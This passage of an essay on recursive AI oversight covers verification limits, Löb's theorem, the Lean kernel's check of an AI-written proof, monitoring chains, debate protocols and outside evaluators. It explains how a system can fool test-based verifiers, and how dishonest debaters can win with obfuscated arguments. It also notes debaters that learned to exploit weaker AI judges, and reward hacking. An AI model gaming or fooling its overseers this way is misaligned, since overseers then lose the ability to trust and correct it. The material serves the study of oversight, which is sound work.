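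The formal version is about systems that rewrite themselves. It relies on a theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether a safety property will still hold after the system next changes itself. Gumbau Mezquita derives this by applying Rice's theorem to the property of *staying* safe instead of being safe.

The theorem about self-modification is sound as a statement about all possible systems, but the argument for the tower wrongly applies it to one particular supervisor at each level. Someone could still find a proof about the supervisor developers actually built, as mathematicians did for the program that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify a single fixed system at a single moment.

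The argument also assumes that every supervisor rewrites its own code. The paper gives a reason to think a supervisor must be able to carry out any computation, but no good reason to think it must be able to change its code, which developers can leave unchanged.

A supervisor doesn't have to work out what a system will do if the system must prove that its actions are safe. In a method called *proof-carrying code*, the system must attach a proof of safety to an action before taking it, and a simple program checks the proof. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system must then give up safe actions whose proofs are too complex. This may make a general AI much less useful, but it doesn't lead to an endless regress of supervisors.

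Another of the paper's theorems shows how to fool any verifier that judges a system by testing it on a limited set of inputs. The system behaves well on those inputs and badly on others, like a pupil who simplifies fractions by striking out shared digits and is tested only on the four fractions where that works. The theorem applies only to verifiers that look at behaviour, although Gumbau Mezquita presents it as a limit on all practical verification. A verifier that examines the method can cover infinitely many cases at once. For example, we can know that dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number never changes its value without testing every fraction. So the theorem is a good argument for process feedback.

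### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from Rice's theorem. They stress that it is about *arbitrary* programs, and recommend building AI systems from parts already proved to have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps, for example by using a built-in counter. If a system always stops and its input has a fixed maximum size, we can in principle check it completely by trying every input.

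In practice, this works only for tiny inputs. An input of 100 bits, enough for about 12 typed characters, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to check it.

Melo and colleagues suggest the less demanding approach of running a judge program on each output and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system then provably never gives an output that the judge rejects, however bad the model inside it is. In one of their examples, a model estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the estimate to be between 0 and 1. This guarantees a valid probability, but not an accurate estimate. They say that the main difficulty is defining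 the judge, so this proof depends on already having a good overseer.

An *agent* that uses the model repeatedly is harder to cover with such a proof, because the judge may approve each output even when the sequence does harm, as with the multi-step hacks that MONA is meant to prevent. Melo and colleagues would limit the number of steps for the whole agent, so that it too always stops. They acknowledge that this wouldn't make the agent safe, but a computer could then in principle determine whether it is.

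Gumbau Mezquita replies that even a finite problem can be too large to check. Chess is finite and every position has a correct verdict, but there are around 10⁴⁴ positions, far too many for any monitor to go through. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking one finite machine doesn't cover the machines it might turn itself into. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether a property holds across *all* finite structures, which here stand for all possible hardware configurations.

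The objection that checking takes too many steps is strong against trying every input, but a proof can sometimes cover them all in far fewer steps. The objection based on Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters less because it applies to a system that might turn into any finite machine, and Melo and colleagues recommend against building such a system.

### Why a system can't vouch for all its own proofs

A self-modifying system would not need an outside check on every change if it could prove that its next version was trustworthy. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. If they all reason from the same axioms, an agent could trust its successors by proving that whatever they conclude will be true, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to such a proof.

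Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules for proving things, that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The proof uses a sentence L, which means "if T proves L, then P". Sentences that refer to themselves in this way look suspicious, but Kurt Gödel showed how to build them out of arithmetic. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Then:

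1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Together these give P, so T proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves "if T proves L, then P".
4. But that sentence is L, so T has proved L. By step 1, T proves P.

Suppose T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every sentence P, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1. So a system free of contradictions can't prove this about itself for every sentence. It can't do so for a successor with the same axioms or stronger ones either, because such a successor can prove everything the original system can.

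T may be able to endorse a *weaker* successor, but this can't continue indefinitely. An agent with ten extra axioms might trust one with nine, which might trust one with eight, and so on until the last agent can't approve any successor.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which also describes partial ways around it. One of these replaces the goal "nothing bad ever happens" with "nothing bad happens for the next κ steps", where κ is an unspecified number. The successor takes over one step later, so the parent has to trust it for only κ − 1 steps. Because this is slightly less than full endorsement, it avoids Löb's theorem, and the successor can treat its own successor in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought such technical methods only partially addressed the underlying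 puzzle.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* compares a program with its successor instead. Program X accepts a successor Y if there is a proof in ordinary arithmetic that Y won't lose any sooner than X would, where losing can mean doing something unsafe. If X is safe for at least one step, then so is Y. Handing over control takes a step, so X is then safe for at least two, and so on forever. X never has to prove that arithmetic is reliable, but the people who rely on X have to believe it.

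Systems can also use probabilities instead of proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor, the market of traders described in the previous section, comes to trust its future self. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 90%. The trust is approximate and may take a very long time to develop. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results like this one seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious-looking solutions. But this theorem is only about beliefs, so it doesn't show that a later version will have the same goals.

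Löb's theorem is less of a setback for overseers than it may seem, because a system's endorsement of itself was never strong evidence that it is reliable. A system with a contradiction in its axioms can prove anything, including that it is perfectly reliable. Similarly, a teacher who wrongly believes that digits can be cancelled in fractions would approve their own marking.

### A small checker for very long proofs

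Mathematicians already have a supervisor that can check work far beyond its own abilities. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the part that does the checking, the *kernel*, as a small trusted component that every proof has to pass. The kernel cannot find proofs, but it applies the same rules to each one, whether a person or an AI wrote it or someone guessed it.

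On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that is closely tied to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Someone who read a line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had confirmed that:

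- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent tools.
- The proof is valid, according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers.

Nobody had to trust Alpöge or the AI. Lean's official manual, in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them. For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers read an exported copy of the proof that couldn't run any code of its own. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took just over three. (Both used dozens of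 processor threads.)

This is a good counterexample to the claim that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. It also avoids the regress in the way suggested earlier, because the kernel is a fixed program much simpler than the proof's author.

Lean's kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 a false proof got past both the kernel and an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, through unrelated faults that developers have since fixed. Lean's creator describes the faults and repairs in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Paulson (2026) wrote at the time, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. Shortly afterwards, an AI search found several more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. So a separately written checker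 adds some protection, but only against mistakes it doesn't share.

Lean's developers then proved that a supervisor was reliable, which Gumbau Mezquita's tower seems to rule out. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the checker con-leche comes with a proof that everything it accepts is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

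One of the two things left to trust is the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. It might have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, another programming language, along with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

The other is mathematics itself. The proof about con-leche assumes that a certain version of set theory is consistent, meaning that it has no contradictions. According to Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lean's own logic is consistent exactly if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent when extended with an axiom for infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are a kind of enormous set. By Gödel's theorem, Lean can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so people have to accept an assumption of this sort, which is far safer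 than assuming that an AI judge has good intentions.

### What the kernel leaves to people

As the Lean manual puts it, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". For the Riemann hypothesis this was easy. The formal statement takes two lines, and in ordinary notation it is roughly:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2

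Experts had vetted the formal statement before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported the statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Other statements are easier to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no such n would exist, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

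In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches. But the blog also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper is about a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, and its Lean code proves only a corollary.

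Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the blog post appeared, its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. Checking a statement like this is itself a serious oversight task, even though the kernel has checked the proof.

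A formal proof can also differ from the argument that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The formal theorem stands, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Similarly, a right answer doesn't show that the steps written in a chain of thought produced it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. As with Rice's theorem, the result concerns all possible inputs, and people can still check a particular translation.

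DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this approach misses the point of mathematics. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted only after people have read it, criticised it and used it in their own work. In their view, a flood of machine-made proofs uses up the attention this requires. That is a reasonable worry about mathematical understanding, but it is less of a problem for oversight, where people use a kernel because nobody can read 17 million lines. People do still have to understand the statement being proved, which takes the attention that DeMillo and Lipton want to protect.

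Most of what people want from an AI supervisor has not been stated formally. Developers might prove that a supervisor always stops, or that it never accepts an invalid proof. To prove that it never approves a manipulative answer, they would first have to define manipulation precisely enough to state in Lean. Lean's kernel could then check the proof, but only people could judge whether the definition left out a kind of manipulation they would object to.

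## Who checks the last overseer?

A proof kernel can be the last checker only for claims stated formally. For most other claims, the checking ends with people, who can be careless, biased or corrupt. Economists have studied this version of the regress for decades, because companies and governments rely on inspectors who must themselves be inspected.

### Guards in a circle

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband hires to watch his wife. Hurwicz (2007) took up the question in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every guard needs another guard, there must be infinitely many guards, which Hurwicz notes are not usually available.

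Hurwicz points out that the guards can form a circle instead of a line. Suppose guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, every guard has a watcher and three are enough. Elections can work in a similar way. The police watch the citizens, officials supervise the police, and the citizens can vote the officials out. Kennedy's two meta-levels, which repaired faults in each other, formed a circle of two.

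The circle works only if watching people makes them honest. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that guards in a circle can collude more easily because they have some influence over their own watchers. Guard 1 could offer to ignore guard 3's failings if guard 3 lets guard 2 ignore guard 1's.

Strulovici proves that a straight chain fails too if its members care only about money. In the model, each monitor can pay to investigate the one below and earns a reward for exposing wrongdoing, but the two can agree to hide it instead. To prevent bribery, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as that person's fine. But a large reward tempts a monitor to accuse people without investigating. Only a fine larger than the reward can deter this, because investigations sometimes miss wrongdoing. The next monitor up therefore needs an even larger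 reward.

Suppose an investigation costs $10 and finds existing wrongdoing 80% of the time, and no reward can exceed $100. Under Strulovici's formula, rewards must then grow by about 2% per level, so rewards that start at $10 pass the limit after 114 levels. No real chain is that long, but a short one fails too, because nobody checks the top monitor, who can therefore make accusations without investigating. The monitor below then gains nothing from honest work, and the same is true at each level down to the bottom.

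The theorem assumes that nobody in the chain has ethical motives. Hurwicz believed that some judges and officials sincerely want to enforce the rules, and Strulovici concludes that institutions need such people. AI overseers don't take money, but the theorem is still a reason not to rely on rewards alone to keep a chain of them honest, because the chain, like Demski's designs, needs something trustworthy to start from.

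### Planting a theft

Hurwicz also describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior officials ended this with a sting operation, which helped their careers. Rahman (2010), in a draft of *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), describes a system in which such stings are routine.

In Rahman's example, Ann owns a restaurant and has no time to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night.

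Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

Some made-up numbers show how often Ann needs to do this. Suppose Bob would pay $4 to avoid counting. The table gives his average gain per night under three arrangements:

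| What Bob does | Ann takes money 1 night in 4, pays $20 | Ann takes money 1 night in 10, pays $20 | Ann takes money 1 night in 10, pays $100 on those nights and $11.11 on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports honestly | $16 | $16 | $16 |
| Always reports a match | $15 | $18 | $10 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $5 | $2 | $10 |

When Ann takes money only one night in ten and pays a flat $20, Bob does best by never counting. The last column uses a formula from Rahman, which pays more for catching a theft when thefts are rare. Ann still pays the same on average for honest counting, but Bob now earns much less by guessing.

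Many organisations already run tests like this. The US Transportation Security Administration puts images of bombs on baggage screeners' monitors, and police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

AI researchers can test a judge by planting errors for it to find. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) suggests introducing a mistake into a published physics paper and asking an AI to detect it. The hidden motivation that Anthropic's automated investigator had to find was also planted. Planted errors let developers measure how often a judge misses something without waiting for people to discover its real mistakes.

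The planted errors have to resemble real ones. An AI can find a flipped sign by checking the algebra, without understanding any physics. A harder test would apply a formula outside the range where it holds but keep the algebra consistent. Someone then has to confirm that the change is a mistake and not an acceptable alternative.

Rahman acknowledges that the scheme can also fail if the worker tells the monitor what the employer has secretly arranged. If planted errors have a recognisable style, an AI judge might spot them without being told.

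Under Ann's deal, if a waiter steals $50 on a night when she has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage for correctly reporting the mismatch. Rahman's full model avoids this because the worker has good reason to follow the employer's instructions. But a test of an AI judge can go wrong in the same way when the judge reports a real error in work the testers thought was correct.

### When the answer key is wrong

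*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers from the experts who contributed them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, at first seemed to get several of them wrong. Further consultation with the experts revealed subtle errors in their solutions. After these were corrected, Astra was right on 49 of the 50.

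A developer who had used the original solutions for training would have penalised the model for right answers. There may be other errors too. The researchers rechecked problems where Astra and an expert disagreed, so they would probably have missed a mistake that both made.

*Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports a similar case from the International Physics Olympiad. Before the main experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview review the problems and the official solutions. It found a few errors, which people then confirmed. The researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly pointed out these errors before.

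People made the final judgment in both cases, but an AI showed them where to look. This works when people can recognise a mistake once it is pointed out.

### Twenty minutes of research

People who don't know the subject have a harder job. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers gave their own view, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

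The freelancers were right 74% of the time, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%. The half of the freelancers who also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, scored 73%. Ten other people who worked without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any claim in the explanation took it as support for the conclusion. Offering one group of freelancers a $15 bonus per right answer didn't prevent this.

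In an earlier experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with an AI. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Some had first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Reading these made no clear difference overall, but seemed to help on the questions the AI got wrong.

The AI models in these experiments are old, and experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested checks were likely to help. A newer model would be right more often, but that might make people even less likely to look for its mistakes.

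### Arguing down to one step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed overseeing AI through *debate*, which is based on showing people both sides. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The debaters do most of the searching for the point on which the answer depends.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. They can use the halving search described earlier, in which one states the value at the midpoint and the other accepts or disputes it. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it with a calculator.

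Arguments about code can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two AIs disagree about whether a large change to a program works. They narrow the disagreement to one function, then to one step that uses a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company is running. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

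Irving and colleagues compared debate with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they need. Suppose the judge's time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With one untrusted adviser, the judge can confirm answers that have a short proof, which is roughly the class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it took. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

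A board game shows why a second debater helps. To prove that White can force a win, a single adviser might have to cover every possible reply by Black, which could mean 10⁴⁰ lines of play. Two debaters can play one game instead. If White can force a win, the debater who says so always has a move that keeps the win.

### Flaws that nobody can find

That result assumes that debaters can work out anything, which real debaters can't. Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false claim with 1,000 smaller claims, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the argument contains an error but not where it is. A guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking out the false claim, so the judge will probably be shown a true one and side with the dishonest debater. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

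Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, divides the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the *estimator*, gives each claim a probability. The prover must then pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. On average, one of them would then be false, so the judge has no reason to accept a conclusion that needs all of them. To win, the prover would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do reliably if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

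Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. But some sound arguments lose too. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims that are all true but hard to confirm, the estimator can defeat the argument by assigning each one a slightly lower probability. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with an argument whose conclusion would survive small changes in these probabilities. The protocol rejects fragile arguments because it can't distinguish which of them are sound.

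The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of this kind of stability was faulty. Three of the current version's authors found and fixed the error.

### A judge who sometimes slips

The judge can get it wrong even when only one step is left. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what happens when a fallible person checks details of an AI's argument one at a time. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough checks pass.

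Suppose a false claim would pass each check at most half the time if the person made no mistakes, but the person makes a mistake on 2% of checks. Assume also that the AI answers every question properly when its claim is true:

| Number of checks | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |

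Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but makes a true one more likely to be wrongly rejected. More checks also leave less attention for each. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that several small checks, if they are easy enough, can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check with the same total effort can't.

The method needs a known limit on how often a false claim passes a check. Choosing checks at random can provide one. If a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks at least one, checking a single requirement at random has at least a 1 in 50 chance of finding a broken one. It is hard to see what would provide such a limit if the question were whether an AI's advice is manipulative.

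### Debates in front of people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and related methods on 507 people. Each question was about a little-known development in science or technology and had one true and one false answer. About half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Those in the debate group chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others heard from a single AI assigned to defend one answer, whether or not it was true.

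| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI defending an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

(The votes come from regrouping people in the debate experiments.)

Debate helped people, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The debate group started well below 50%, and people who just guessed again would also have moved closer to 50%. Even after the debate, they were wrong about 42% of the time. Discussion with other people didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. People's confidence was more informative, since those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

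With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the fall. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate, which fits Kohli's finding that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results, according to Carro and colleagues. Debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text that was hidden from the judge. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

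Debate is ultimately meant for training AI, and some evidence now suggests it can help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less reward hacking when another AI criticised each answer before an AI judge gave feedback than in ordinary training on the judge's feedback. But in another 2026 experiment, which Carro and colleagues mention, debaters got better at mathematics and also learned to exploit a weaker AI judge.

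### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers usually design, test and report on their own oversight systems, so the last overseer is usually the developer itself. Some have begun to give outside evaluators access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

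The agreements differ in what the evaluators can see and publish:

| Evaluators | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited rights to publish |
| The four organisations at OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

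The right to publish matters because these evaluators have little other power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order a bank to change, but METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Customers, employees, investors or lawmakers have to read the report and act on it, much like the voters in Hurwicz's lecture. If a company redacts something important, those readers may never learn of it.

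Who checks the evaluators is less settled. A company has much more reason to look for mistakes in a critical report than in a favourable one, so, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it will be better at catching false alarms than missed problems. The four organisations at OpenAI might notice problems the others missed, but only where their work overlaps. METR can compare two companies from the inside, though any blind spot it has could affect its work at both.

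Evaluators also need a company's permission for access, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Strulovici's work on collusion suggests that this incentive is a concern even if everyone involved is honest today.

Rahman's method could be used to test the evaluators. Someone could plant a known fault, such as a gap in a company's monitoring or a model with a hidden motivation, and see whether the evaluators report it. The company would have to cooperate, but an independent group should choose the faults, because a company might pick ones that are easy to find. If the group published how many faults the evaluators caught, outsiders could judge the evaluators without repeating their work.
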